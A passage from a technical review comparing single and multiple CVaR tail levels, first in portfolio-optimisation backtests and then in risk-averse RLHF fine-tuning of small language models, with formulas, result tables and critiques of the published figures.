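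One could try to make the choice easier by converting a mixture into a single equivalent level. van Beesten (2024), in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, does this with a family of generalised means. For losses that follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the equivalent tail fraction is

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{eq}}=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\alpha_k^{-\xi}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

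where ξ measures tail heaviness, as before, and must be below 1. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean. A single CVaR at this level has the same value as the mixture, but only for losses with that tail shape.

| Loss distribution | ξ | Equal weights on 0.01 to 0.05 | Equal weights on 0.10 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
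| Heavy-tailed | 1/2 | 0.024 | 0.003 |

The five-level average stays close to a single level near 0.03 whatever the tail's shape, because its levels are close together. The mixture of 0.10 and 0.001 can be equivalent to a single level anywhere from 0.05 to 0.003, depending on the tail's shape. A developer who mixes levels this far apart can't tell how strict the objective is without knowing that shape, which is hard to estimate when harmful completions are rare. Van Beesten also notes that no rule for combining levels into one number is uniquely compelling.

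Averaging makes the objective change gradually as the developer adjusts it. Moving 1 per cent of the total weight from α = 0.05 to α = 0.01 raises the weight on the worst 1 per cent of outcomes from 45.7 to 46.5 and lowers the other four weights by 0.2 each. Model A's score rises by 0.15. CVaR at a single level also changes continuously, so the more distinctive benefit of averaging is at the edge of the tail. Weight falls from 20 to 0 at that boundary under α = 0.05 alone, but only from 4 to 0 under the five-level average, so it matters less which completions fall just inside the tail.

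A small adjustment to the weights can still reverse the ranking of two options, but it can't turn the best option into a very bad one. If a developer moves a share δ of the weight from a looser level to a stricter one, the previous best can be worse than the new best by at most δ times the difference between the previous best's CVaRs at the two levels.

### Minimising the largest gap

Nakagawa and colleagues avoid setting the weights directly. For each level, they first find C_k, the lowest CVaR that any allowed portfolio can reach. They then look for one portfolio x that comes reasonably close to all these values at once:

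$$\min_x\;\max_k\big\{\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_k}(x)-C_k\big\}$$

Without the subtraction, the strictest level would always have the largest CVaR and the other levels would have no effect. Nakagawa and colleagues proved that the problem is still a linear programme even with their added penalty on trading. The method implicitly weights the levels because it compares gaps in units of loss. Dividing each gap by C_k, for example, would give a different compromise.

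In a simplified example of the compromise, an investor puts a share x of their money in one asset and the rest in another. Suppose the gap is 2(1 − x) at the strict level and x at the loose level. The larger gap is smallest at x = 2/3, where the two lines cross and both gaps are 2/3. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits draw the same kind of picture for the larger of two portfolio losses, whose minimum lies at the kink where two straight lines meet.

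The largest gap changes continuously at that kink, but its slope jumps. Just below x = 2/3, the strict level has the larger gap, so it is the binding level and alone determines the direction of the next step. Just above, the loose level alone determines it. The outcomes that influence the step therefore change abruptly. If the two levels are 0.01 and 0.05, the weight on the worst 1 per cent of outcomes falls from 100 to 20 at the switch, while the weight on the next 4 per cent rises from 0 to 20.

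Minimising a weighted average in the same example has the opposite problem. With weight w on the strict level, the objective is linear in x with slope 1 − 3w. The best x is 0 when w is below 1/3 and 1 when it is above, so the investor moves everything from one asset to the other as w crosses 1/3. Near the switch, choosing the wrong side raises the objective only slightly. If w rises from 0.32 to 0.34 and the investor stays at x = 0, the objective is 0.68 instead of 0.66. The largest-gap method avoids this all-or-nothing choice by using the point where weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would balance. In effect, the data determine those weights, and a new sample can change them sharply.

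Linear programming software handles the kink easily because it accounts for all the levels at once. The kink would cause more trouble when training a language model one batch at a time. Suppose the true gaps at α = 0.01 and α = 0.05 are equal, and losses follow the earlier exponential example. With 512 completions per batch, sampling noise would give each level the larger estimated gap in about half the batches, so the gradient would keep switching between two very different weight profiles. The estimated largest gap would also be about 0.17 too high on average, because taking the larger of two noisy estimates favours positive errors.

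The best attainable values, C_k, are also harder to find for a language model. An investor can find them by solving one linear programme per level, although the results, like any optimised CVaR estimate, will tend to be too low. A language model would need a separate training run for each level, so five levels would mean five runs before the combined one could start, and none would be certain to find the true minimum. If the run at α = 0.01 stopped at a poor solution, its C_k would be too high and the gap at that level would look smaller than it was. The combined run would then give too little weight to the worst completions.

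## Portfolio backtests with one tail level and with several

Testing whether it helps to combine tail levels takes far less computation with portfolios than with language models, because it requires no training runs. Nakagawa and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test. They used monthly US stock returns from 1989 to 2018 in two standard data sets from the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. One sorts stocks into 25 groups by company size and the ratio of book value to market price, and the other sorts them into 48 industries. Each group counts as one asset. They used the first 15 years to choose settings and reported results for 2004 to 2018.

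### How far one percentage point moves a portfolio

For each month, Nakagawa and colleagues found the portfolio with the lowest CVaR over the previous 120 months at each of five confidence levels from 0.95 to 0.99. They did not allow short selling, so an optimum always existed. They added up the absolute differences in weights between portfolios at neighbouring levels and averaged the totals over time.

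| Change in β | Months in the tail | Tail weight that moves | Weight difference, 25 assets | Weight difference, 48 assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 6 to 4.8 | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.96 to 0.97 | 4.8 to 3.6 | 21% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 3.6 to 2.4 | 28% | 49% | 25% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 2.4 to 1.2 | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| Average | | | 48% | 39% |

The weight difference counts every shift twice, once for the asset whose weight falls and once for the asset whose weight rises. An average of 48 per cent therefore means that about 24 per cent of the money is in different assets, which is still a lot for a change of one percentage point in β.

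The last step is the largest because so few months remain in the tail. At 0.99 the tail holds 1.2 months, so the worst month gets 83 per cent of the weight in a portfolio's CVaR and the second worst gets 17 per cent. At 0.98 the two worst months get 42 per cent each, so raising β from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the worst month's weight. Between 0.95 and 0.96, that weight rises only from 17 to 21 per cent. The third column of the table gives the share of tail weight that moves between months at each step. This share rises steadily, as does the weight difference with 25 assets. The figures for 48 assets are less regular, but the last step is again the largest by a wide margin.

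Noise probably accounts for much of these differences, though some may arise because investors who care about different levels should hold different portfolios. With 48 assets, 120 months give 2.5 observations per asset, whereas Caccioli, Kondor and Papp calculated that an investor who can sell borrowed assets needs 24 per asset at β = 0.95 to keep the excess risk below 10 per cent. One could check for noise by estimating two portfolios at the same level from separate samples and seeing whether they differ as much as portfolios at neighbouring levels do, but Nakagawa and colleagues did not do this.

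Reported turnover, the share of the portfolio that an investor sells and replaces in a year, was 17 to 30 per cent for single levels with 25 assets and 35 to 42 per cent with 48. These modest figures make the sensitivity to β look worse. With 25 assets, an investor who switched β from 0.98 to 0.99 would have to trade about 29 per cent of the portfolio, roughly as much as a whole year of rebalancing required at either level.

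A portfolio can have low turnover and still be highly sensitive to β. Consecutive estimates share 119 of their 120 months, so even a badly estimated portfolio can stay almost unchanged from one month to the next. Some turnover also comes from rebalancing after price changes, which involves no estimation. This alone gave an equally weighted portfolio turnover of 17 and 37 per cent in the two data sets. Turnover is therefore good evidence about trading costs and stability over time, but weak evidence about whether the choice of tail level matters.

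### Five levels in one linear programme

The multi-level method is the largest-gap method from the previous section, with a penalty on trading. Let w be the vector of portfolio weights, w⁻ the weights before rebalancing, and r_q the vector of asset returns in month q, for Q months. As before, C_k is the lowest attainable CVaR at level k. The combined programme is

$$\min_{w,\,C,\,t,\,z,\,u}\;C+\lambda\sum_i u_i$$

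subject to

$$t_k+\frac{1}{\alpha_kQ}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}z_{qk}\le C+C_k,\qquad z_{qk}\ge -w^\top r_q-t_k,\qquad z_{qk}\ge 0$$

$$u_i\ge w_i-w_i^-,\qquad u_i\ge w_i^--w_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,\qquad w_i\ge 0$$

The first constraint applies the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at each level. At the optimum, z_qk is the amount by which month q's loss exceeds the threshold t_k, and C is the largest gap. The variable u_i is the absolute change in the weight of asset i, and λ sets the penalty on trading.

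Nakagawa and colleagues compared this method with the five single-level portfolios and with a plain average of the five. Return per unit of risk is the annual return divided by its standard deviation, and the worst drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak.

| Portfolio | Return per unit of risk, 25 / 48 assets | Worst drawdown, 25 / 48 assets | Annual turnover, 25 / 48 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
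| Single levels (range) | 0.52–0.56 / 0.89–0.95 | 57–62% / 45–50% | 17–30% / 35–42% |
| Average of the five portfolios | 0.54 / 0.94 | 59% / 47% | 22% / 37% |
| Multi-level, no trading penalty | 0.56 / 0.96 | 54% / 35% | 1,001% / 960% |
| Multi-level, with trading penalty | 0.59 / 1.11 | 53% / 35% | 34% / 750% |

The multi-level portfolio with the penalty has the best return per unit of risk and the smallest drawdown in both data sets. Its higher return per unit of risk may not come from combining levels, because without the penalty the multi-level portfolio only matches the best single level, at 0.56 against 0.56 in one data set and 0.96 against 0.95 in the other. The lead appears only when the penalty is added, and Nakagawa and colleagues did not add a penalty to any single-level portfolio. They also selected between a 120-month and an 84-month window for the multi-level portfolio, but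 used only 120 months for the single-level ones. A fairer test would make the penalty and both windows available to every method.

The smaller drawdown does appear without the penalty. But the worst drawdown in each data set is a single observation, almost certainly from the 2008 crash. The return ratios are also imprecise, since a ratio estimated from 15 years of returns has a standard error of about 0.26. Comparisons between similar portfolios are more precise, but Nakagawa and colleagues reported no significance tests.

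With 48 assets, the multi-level portfolio did well partly because of its high return, which has little to do with avoiding losses. It returned 17.3 per cent a year, against 10.8 to 12.9 per cent for the single-level portfolios, and was more volatile than any of them. The obvious measure of success would be CVaR over the test period at each of the five levels, but the results don't include it, so we can't tell whether the multi-level portfolio came close to the best at any level.

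### The cost of trading

A turnover of 1,001 per cent a year means replacing about 83 per cent of the portfolio every month, which is strange for a method meant to reduce instability. Nakagawa and colleagues offer no explanation. Part of the cause may be that the largest-gap objective can jump when a different level becomes the binding one, as described in the previous section. But this does not obviously explain such a large effect, because the five single-level portfolios change slowly and the data barely change between months. Perhaps many quite different portfolios have almost the same largest gap, so a tiny change in the data moves the optimum from one to another.

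The penalty reduced turnover to 34 per cent with 25 assets but only to 750 per cent with 48, and they concede that the value of λ they selected for 48 assets was too weak. They chose λ from four values, ranging from 0.001 to 0.05, using the first 15 years of data. Replacing the whole portfolio adds 2λ to the objective, so at λ = 0.001 a complete replacement is worthwhile whenever it cuts the largest gap by more than 0.2 percentage points of monthly loss.

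The returns in the table exclude trading costs. If each trade cost 0.5 per cent of the amount traded, the multi-level portfolio with 48 assets, which has a turnover of 750 per cent, would lose 3.75 percentage points a year. Its return per unit of risk would fall from 1.11 to about 0.87, no better than the worst single-level portfolio after costs. With 25 assets, the penalised portfolio would lose only 0.17 percentage points and keep its small lead.

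As with the penalties on extreme positions, a large enough λ would make the portfolio stable regardless of the data. The equal-weight portfolio also trades little, even though its weights don't depend on tail risk.

### Averaging the portfolios

Averaging the five single-level portfolios is much simpler than solving the combined programme, and it kept turnover at 22 and 37 per cent, only slightly below the five portfolios' mean turnover of 23 and 39 per cent. If the five had traded in unrelated directions, many of their trades would have cancelled out. The small difference suggests that the portfolios mostly change in the same way when new data arrive, which makes sense because all five depend on the same few bad months.

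In any month, the averaged portfolio's loss is the average of the five portfolios' losses. Since CVaR is convex, the averaged portfolio's CVaR at any level is no higher than the mean of the five portfolios' CVaRs at that level.

This guarantee does not carry over to language models. If a developer picks one of five fine-tuned models at random for each prompt, this mixes the models' outputs but doesn't average their losses. In the earlier example, models A and B have CVaRs of 3.8 and 4 at a tail fraction of 0.05. If each writes half the completions, the worst 100 out of 2,000 consist of one that scores 100, nine that score 10, and 90 that score 4. Their average is 5.5, so the mixture is worse than either model alone, because its tail contains the worst completions of both. The guarantee also fails if the developer averages the models' parameters, because harm is not a convex function of the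 parameters.

### A follow-up with more data

Nakagawa, Abe and Kuroki (2023), in *Doubly Robust Mean-CVaR Portfolio*, used five years of daily data for each estimate, or about 1,260 observations. Of these, 63 fall in the tail at β = 0.95 and about 13 at 0.99. They tested on the 48 industries from 1981 to 2020 and on the larger US stocks in an MSCI index from 2001 to 2020.

They also wanted to deal with errors in estimated expected returns. If μ̂ is the vector of estimated returns and Σ_μ describes the uncertainty in those estimates, their programme is

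$$\min_{d,\,w}\;d-\hat\mu^\top w+\delta\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_\mu w}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_k}(w)\le C_k+d\,|C_k|$$

Here d is the largest gap as a proportion of the best attainable CVaR, not in units of loss. The last term of the objective makes the portfolio robust by replacing the estimated return with the worst return in an ellipsoid of plausible values around the estimate. The parameter δ sets the size of the ellipsoid.

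| Annual turnover | 48 industries | Larger US stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Single levels, with a minimum expected return | 48–61% | 218–246% |
| Five levels, with the same minimum | 57% | 209% |
| New programme, labelled "0%" | 28% | 169% |
| New programme, labelled "1%", "5%" and "10%" | 27% | 154% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison of one level with several, because both types of portfolio face the same constraints. Combining levels had a small effect on turnover. With 48 industries, the five-level portfolio traded slightly more than the single-level portfolios did on average (57 against 53 per cent), but with individual stocks it traded less (209 against 231 per cent).

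The large drop is in the third row, and its meaning depends on the undefined label "0%". Nakagawa, Abe and Kuroki say only that they took δ from 99, 95 and 90 per cent confidence intervals, which match the labels 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The label "0%" more likely means δ = 0, with no robustness at all, than the 100 per cent interval this pattern implies. That interval would make δ infinite, and the programme would then minimise only variance, but the "0%" portfolio was the most volatile of the four in both data sets.

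On that reading, changing the objective reduced turnover with 48 industries from 57 to 28 per cent, and robustness reduced it by only one more point. With individual stocks, robustness accounts for about a quarter of the drop. The most likely cause of the rest is that the new programme has no minimum expected return. The older portfolios had to match the average expected return of all the assets, and an investor who must meet a noisy target has to trade whenever the estimates change. The new programme includes expected return in the objective but gives it little weight. An extra 0.01 percentage points a day, or about 2.5 points a year, justifies raising CVaR by just 0.01 per cent of its minimum, assuming the programme used daily returns as fractions. So most of the improvement in stability seems to come from ignoring expected returns, which are hard to estimate.

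The follow-up suggests that combining levels does not inherently lead to turnover near 1,000 per cent. With roughly ten times as many observations per estimate, the five-level portfolio of 48 industries had turnover of 57 per cent, and Nakagawa, Abe and Kuroki mention no trading penalty for it. However, the two studies' figures are not fully comparable. The equal-weight portfolio of 48 industries has turnover of 37 per cent in the first study and 18 per cent in the second. The studies cover different periods, but a gap that large may also mean that they calculated turnover differently.

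The 2020 advantage in drawdown did not recur. The five-level portfolio's worst drawdown was 47 per cent with industries and 36 per cent with stocks, both within the range of the single-level portfolios.

### Sensitivity to the set of levels

Both studies used the same five levels throughout. Neither tested a different set, such as 0.90 to 0.94, or the same set without 0.99. If a single-level portfolio changes a great deal when β moves from 0.98 to 0.99, combining levels is a remedy only if the multi-level portfolio changes much less when the set of levels changes. This would be easy to test by using the weight difference from the 2020 study to compare portfolios built from different sets.

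Dropping the 0.99 portfolio from the plain average of five portfolios changes the average by one fifth of the difference between that portfolio and the mean of the other four. Adding up the published differences between neighbouring levels gives an upper limit for this change of about 25 per cent with 25 assets and 23 per cent with 48. By comparison, moving a single-level portfolio from 0.98 to 0.99 changed the weights by 58 and 72 per cent. The average is therefore less sensitive to the strictest level, which has only a fifth of the weight. The published differences give no similar limit for the largest-gap programme, where one level can determine the result.

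### A wider mixture of levels

Other groups have since compared tail levels, but none of the comparisons below uses the largest-gap programme. The closest is *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (Zhou and Yuan, 2026), which minimises a weighted average of CVaRs and sets the weights from the data.

Zhou and Yuan's argument starts from elliptical returns with a fixed expected return, where every tail level has the same best portfolio. The levels are then different ways of estimating that portfolio, and the investor can choose the least noisy. Zhou and Yuan show that the estimation error has one part that is the same for every choice and another that is proportional to a number set by the choice. For normal returns and a return target equal to the return of the minimum-variance portfolio, their formula gives the following values for this number,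 compared with 1 for minimising variance itself.

| What the investor minimises | Multiplier on the error variance |
|---|---|
| CVaR at β = 0.50 | 1.6 |
| CVaR at β = 0.90 | 2.9 |
| CVaR at β = 0.95 | 4.5 |
| CVaR at β = 0.99 | 13.9 |
| Equal-weighted average of CVaRs at 0.95 to 0.99 | 5.6 |
| Best mixture of all levels | close to 1 |

As in the earlier exponential example, the five-level average falls between its strictest and loosest levels. To do better than 0.95 alone, a mixture needs milder levels, which use more of the data. Zhou and Yuan prove that, under fairly general elliptical returns, the best mixture beats any single level inside the permitted range. With heavy tails it can also beat minimising variance. In simulations with five assets and 500 observations, the mixture they chose from the data had about 19 per cent less squared error in the weights than variance minimisation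 under two heavy-tailed distributions. CVaR at 0.90 had roughly twice as much.

They then tested the method on 30 US industries from January 2000 to July 2026, using 240 months of data per estimate and rebalancing quarterly. The mixture covered ten levels from 0.05 to 0.95, and in the last estimation window it gave the largest weights to the lowest levels. Annual turnover was 212 per cent at β = 0.90, 159 per cent at β = 0.50, 94 per cent for the mixture, and 86 per cent when minimising variance for the same return target.

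Zhou and Yuan also measured each portfolio's average loss in the worst 5 per cent of months after it was chosen. The portfolio that minimised CVaR at 0.50 lost 7.3 per cent, less than the 8.3 per cent lost by the one that used 0.90, even though 0.90 is closer to the tail they measured. The mixture and variance minimisation both lost about 7.6 per cent, with no significant difference between them.

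This is the best evidence that combining levels can stabilise a portfolio, since the mixture led to much less trading than either single level. The benefit depends on the levels having roughly the same best portfolio. Where their best portfolios differ, adding mild levels changes the goal as well as the noise. For example, a mixture dominated by mild levels would favour model A over model B, however precisely the mixture's CVaR was estimated.

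### Comparisons of 95 and 99 per cent

Several recent studies compare the two levels that investors use most, 95 and 99 per cent. Lamptey, Appiah and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization and Tail-Risk Analytics of Actively Managed ETFs*, rebalanced 30 funds using three years of daily returns, which put about 38 days in the tail at 95 per cent and 8 at 99. Without short selling, annual turnover was 2,702 per cent at the 95 per cent level and 2,994 per cent at the 99 per cent level, compared with 1,733 per cent when minimising variance. An increase from the 95 to the 99 per cent level is expected with fewer days in the tail, but this 11 per cent rise is small beside the overall amount of trading.

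The two CVaR portfolios had almost the same losses afterwards. On the worst 1 per cent of days, the portfolio trained at 95 per cent lost an average of 0.440 per cent and the one trained at 99 per cent lost 0.434 per cent. The minimum-variance portfolio lost slightly less than both, at 0.423 per cent. Return per unit of risk was higher for the 95 per cent portfolio without short selling and for the 99 per cent portfolio with it. These ratios deserve little trust, because Lamptey and colleagues report clearly positive ratios for portfolios that lost money even before trading costs in another of their tables.

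The choice of level can also make no difference because one asset has done so well that it wins at every level. In *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026), a study of funds with exposure to Taiwan, one semiconductor fund dominated the portfolio with the best return per unit of CVaR at both 95 and 99 per cent. The sample covered a boom in semiconductor shares, so the agreement between levels doesn't show whether the portfolio is safe.

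Limits on trading can also hide differences between tail levels. Mensah, Jaffri and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs*, built portfolios of 30 funds at both levels, starting from equal weights. Their main rule capped changes in the target weights at about 3.3 per cent of the portfolio a year, so over the 946 trading days of the test, no portfolio at either level could move more than about 12.5 per cent of its money away from the starting weights. Relaxing the cap affected holdings and turnover more than changing the number of simulated scenarios or the random seed. Their 1,008 days of returns contain about 10 observations in the 1 per cent tail. Drawing 10,000 scenarios from a fitted model raises that to about 100, but they caution that all of these derive from the same 1,008 days.

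Another way to use two levels is to limit CVaR at each. *Portfolio Optimization with Robust Covariance and Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraints* (2024) minimises variance while keeping CVaR below one limit at 95 per cent and another at 99 per cent. The largest holding was more than 35 per cent of the portfolio, compared with 30 per cent under a single limit. Turnover was almost 8 per cent higher than for the minimum-variance portfolio without limits. Each extra limit can only remove portfolios from the permitted set, and in a crisis few remain. In March 2020, the largest holding in every version was the bleach maker Clorox.

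## Language models fine-tuned at a single tail level

Few published studies compare tail levels for language models, since each level needs its own training run. Chaudhary and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, testing three levels on a small model when they introduced risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared five levels on three tasks. Their results are the most direct evidence on sensitivity to the tail level, although some of their figures cannot be right.

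### Why a strict level can stop a policy from learning

RA-RLHF starts as ordinary RLHF and becomes more risk-averse as training goes on. It does this because of the "blindness to success" mentioned earlier, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates with a maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where, in a fifth of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points, while the long route avoids the zone. The short route has the higher average return, but the long route does better in the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

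An agent trained with the CVaR policy gradient at α = 0.05 never learned the long route. At times it took that route in up to half of the 400 episodes in a batch, but the returns were too high for those episodes to fall in the worst 5 per cent, so the optimiser never used them. In most training steps there was no gradient, because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the tail episodes and they all had the same return of −32.

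The remedy in the maze experiment was to start at α = 1 and lower the level steadily, reaching the target after 80 per cent of training. With this schedule, the agent learned from successful episodes but settled on the short route, because most of its training had favoured a good average. It learned the long route only when training also included extra episodes with costly guards.

In a driving task with α = 0.01, the schedule and the extra sampling together cut the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent. Plain CVaR training did worse on that measure than training on the average. Training directly on the tail also gave worse tail results in some of the portfolio simulations.

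*Return Capping* (2025) instead proposes keeping every episode and lowering any return above a cap to that cap. If the cap equals the VaR of the best policy, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. Good episodes then count as successes, and the optimiser can make them more likely. In 2026, Luo and Delage still listed blindness to success and discarded samples as weaknesses of the standard method.

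### How risk-averse fine-tuning works

Chaudhary and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters that was already old in 2024. They first fine-tuned it on positive or non-toxic text, so that it would produce some good completions from the start. Each iteration of RA-RLHF then has four steps:

1. The policy writes one completion for each of 128 prompts.
2. The reward model scores the completions.
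3. The algorithm sorts them and keeps the share with the lowest returns.
4. An optimiser updates the policy using only those completions, with the usual KL penalty.

The share that the algorithm keeps at iteration i is

$$a_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i\le i_0\\[4pt] \max\left(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{i-i_0}{i_1-i_0}\right) & \text{if } i>i_0\end{cases}$$

where i₀ is the last iteration that uses full batches and i₁ is the iteration at which the share reaches α. On the main task, where the model completes film reviews, training lasted 194 iterations with i₀ = 30, i₁ = 185 and α = 0.4. The first 30 iterations used all 128 completions. After that, the algorithm dropped one more completion about every two iterations, and the last ten iterations used only the worst 52.

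A model "trained at α = 0.4" therefore spent only about 5 per cent of its training at that level. The algorithm kept an average of 73 per cent of completions over the whole run. With α = 0.2 and the same schedule, the average would be 64 per cent, so halving α changes the training much less than it changes the final tail level. Each run in effect combines many tail levels, although the last and strictest ones may matter most because no later updates can undo their effects.

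The update also differs from Tamar and colleagues' CVaR gradient, which never makes a completion in the tail more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their selection rule as a simplification. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. PPO compares each completion with a prediction of how well the policy would do, and their version shifts these comparisons so that they average zero. Some completions in the tail turn out better than expected and so become more likely. This makes RA-RLHF resemble ordinary RLHF on the prompts that the model handles worst, and Tamar and colleagues' warning about omitting the VaR applies to it.

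The simplification may reduce performance. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each tail level, using a learned VaR threshold, and these models beat the RA-RLHF models in most of the comparisons.

### Results on GPT-2

Chaudhary and colleagues tested three tasks: completing film reviews with positive sentiment, and continuing Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. They reported scores on the most difficult prompts, with three training runs per method. Higher scores are better. The standard deviation between runs is in brackets, and the last column gives the difference between the methods divided by its standard error.

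| Task | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) | 2.0 |
| Wikipedia comments (non-toxicity) | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) | 9.8 |
| Web text (non-toxicity) | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) | 5.0 |

The difference is largest for sentiment, but that result is also the least certain. With only three runs per method, a difference of two standard errors could easily arise by chance. The toxicity results are much more consistent between runs.

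Each of these scores is an average over the model's completions for a tail of prompts, so none of them is a CVaR. A model could improve this average and still write an occasional terrible completion. For film reviews, the tail consists of prompts that score −2.5 or below. For the toxicity tasks, the cut-off was a prompt score of 5. Untrained GPT-2's completions of web text averaged only 3.58 over all prompts, so that tail probably includes a large share of the prompts.

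A high-scoring completion may still not make sense. In one prompt, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the text cuts off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which made the sentiment more positive but contradicted the review.

The improvement on film reviews came with a rise in perplexity from 44.3 to 47.4. Perplexity measures how little probability a model assigns to a fixed text, in this case positive reviews, so lower is better. The rise is modest but exceeds the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.4 for ordinary RLHF and 0.9 for RA-RLHF.

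RA-RLHF also raised the average score over all web-text prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 in a single run. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF optimizes the average directly. Perhaps ordinary training had not finished, and concentrating on difficult prompts sped up learning. Or the RA-RLHF model may have moved further from its starting point, which would fit its higher perplexity. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would help separate these explanations.

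Chaudhary and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The score on difficult prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. They ran each method once, with batches of only eight completions, and training stopped after 70 per cent of the data because of a 24-hour limit on computing time.

Their only comparison of tail levels used GPT-2 on film reviews. Tightening α from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the average reward over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.74, and tightening it to 0.2 raised it to 1.76. Perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then to 48.6. The second step added almost no reward but raised perplexity about as much as the first. They gave no standard deviations for these runs, so the reward differences may be noise. The reward is also averaged over all prompts, so it can't show whether a stricter level improved the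 tail.

In the same experiment, shortening the opening phase of full batches from 30 iterations to one changed the reward from 1.57 to 1.62, which gives little reason to think the phase is necessary. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test a run that used the final α from the beginning, so the schedule as a whole remains untested on language models. The schedule may matter less for these models than in the maze, because they had already learned from good examples and their outputs were scored on a continuous scale, which makes a large tie for the worst score unlikely.

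### Training level and evaluation level

Liu and colleagues trained RA-RLHF models at five tail levels, as baselines for a policy that receives its tail level as an input. Their main experiments used the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M. The safety task, Safe-RLHF, uses prompts that cover 19 categories of harm. The model wrote 64 responses to each test prompt, and the score is the average reward of the worst share of them. Higher scores are better, and the figures are means over five training runs.

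| Training level α | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 8.72 | 8.90 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 6.85 | 8.78 | 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Same as evaluation level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The untrained model scored between −2.83 and −2.38, so training at any level helped a great deal. The trained models' scores had standard deviations of about 0.2.

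Taken at face value, the table shows that training too loosely hurts performance far more than training too strictly. On the worst 20 per cent of responses, the model trained at that level scored 8.58. Relative to that model, the one trained at 0.1 lost only 0.10, while the one trained at 0.3 lost 1.57. On the worst 80 per cent, the model trained at 0.1 lost 0.07. A developer unsure which level matters would therefore do best to choose the strictest.

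The sensitivity to α is also uneven. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the score on the worst 20 per cent by 1.47, about ten standard errors, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 made no clear difference. On the worst 80 per cent, the four models trained at 0.7 or below were almost identical.

The other two tasks were completing film reviews and continuing web text, as in the 2024 experiments. Sentiment is the probability a classifier assigns to "positive", so higher is better. Toxicity is also a probability, and lower is better.

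| Training level α | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.238 | 0.084 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Same as evaluation level | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.104 | 0.079 |

On toxicity, as on the safety task, strict training had little or no downside. On sentiment, it involved a trade-off. The model trained at 0.1 scored highest of the five on the worst 20 per cent but lowest on the worst 80 per cent, with 0.79 against 0.89 for the model trained at 0.9.

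That trade-off is uncertain. The standard deviations for sentiment are about 0.25, so with five runs per level, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.16. The apparent loss from strict training, 0.10, is smaller than this. The gain on the worst 20 per cent, 0.37, is a little over two standard errors.

The deviations look odd, however. For the model trained at 0.9, the mean on the worst 80 per cent is 0.89 and the deviation is 0.26. Since no score can exceed 1, this would require four runs with almost perfect scores and one near 0.43. Perhaps the deviations measure differences between prompts rather than between runs. In that case the runs' scores could be much closer together than the table suggests, and the trade-off could be real.

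None of these experiments trained a model at a tail level α below 0.1. Outputs rarer than one in ten pose a further problem. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that simple sampling discards the 1 − α share of completions outside the tail.

### Errors in the published figures

Some of the scores are impossible under the definition that Liu and colleagues give. With 64 responses per prompt, the four evaluation levels cover the worst 13, 26, 39 and 52 responses. For the sentiment model trained at 0.9, the worst 13 average 0.29 and the worst 52 average 0.89. The other 39 responses in that group must then average

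$$\frac{52\times0.89-13\times0.29}{39}\approx1.09$$

which is impossible for a probability. Averaging over prompts and training runs doesn't change this, and the discrepancy is too large to come from rounding.

The safety scores have a similar problem. For the model trained at 0.7, the published averages imply that the 27th- to 39th-worst responses averaged 12.6, while the 40th to 52nd averaged 10.3. The second group should score at least as well as the first, because the responses are ranked from worst to best. All five models except the one trained at 0.9 have this kind of inconsistency.

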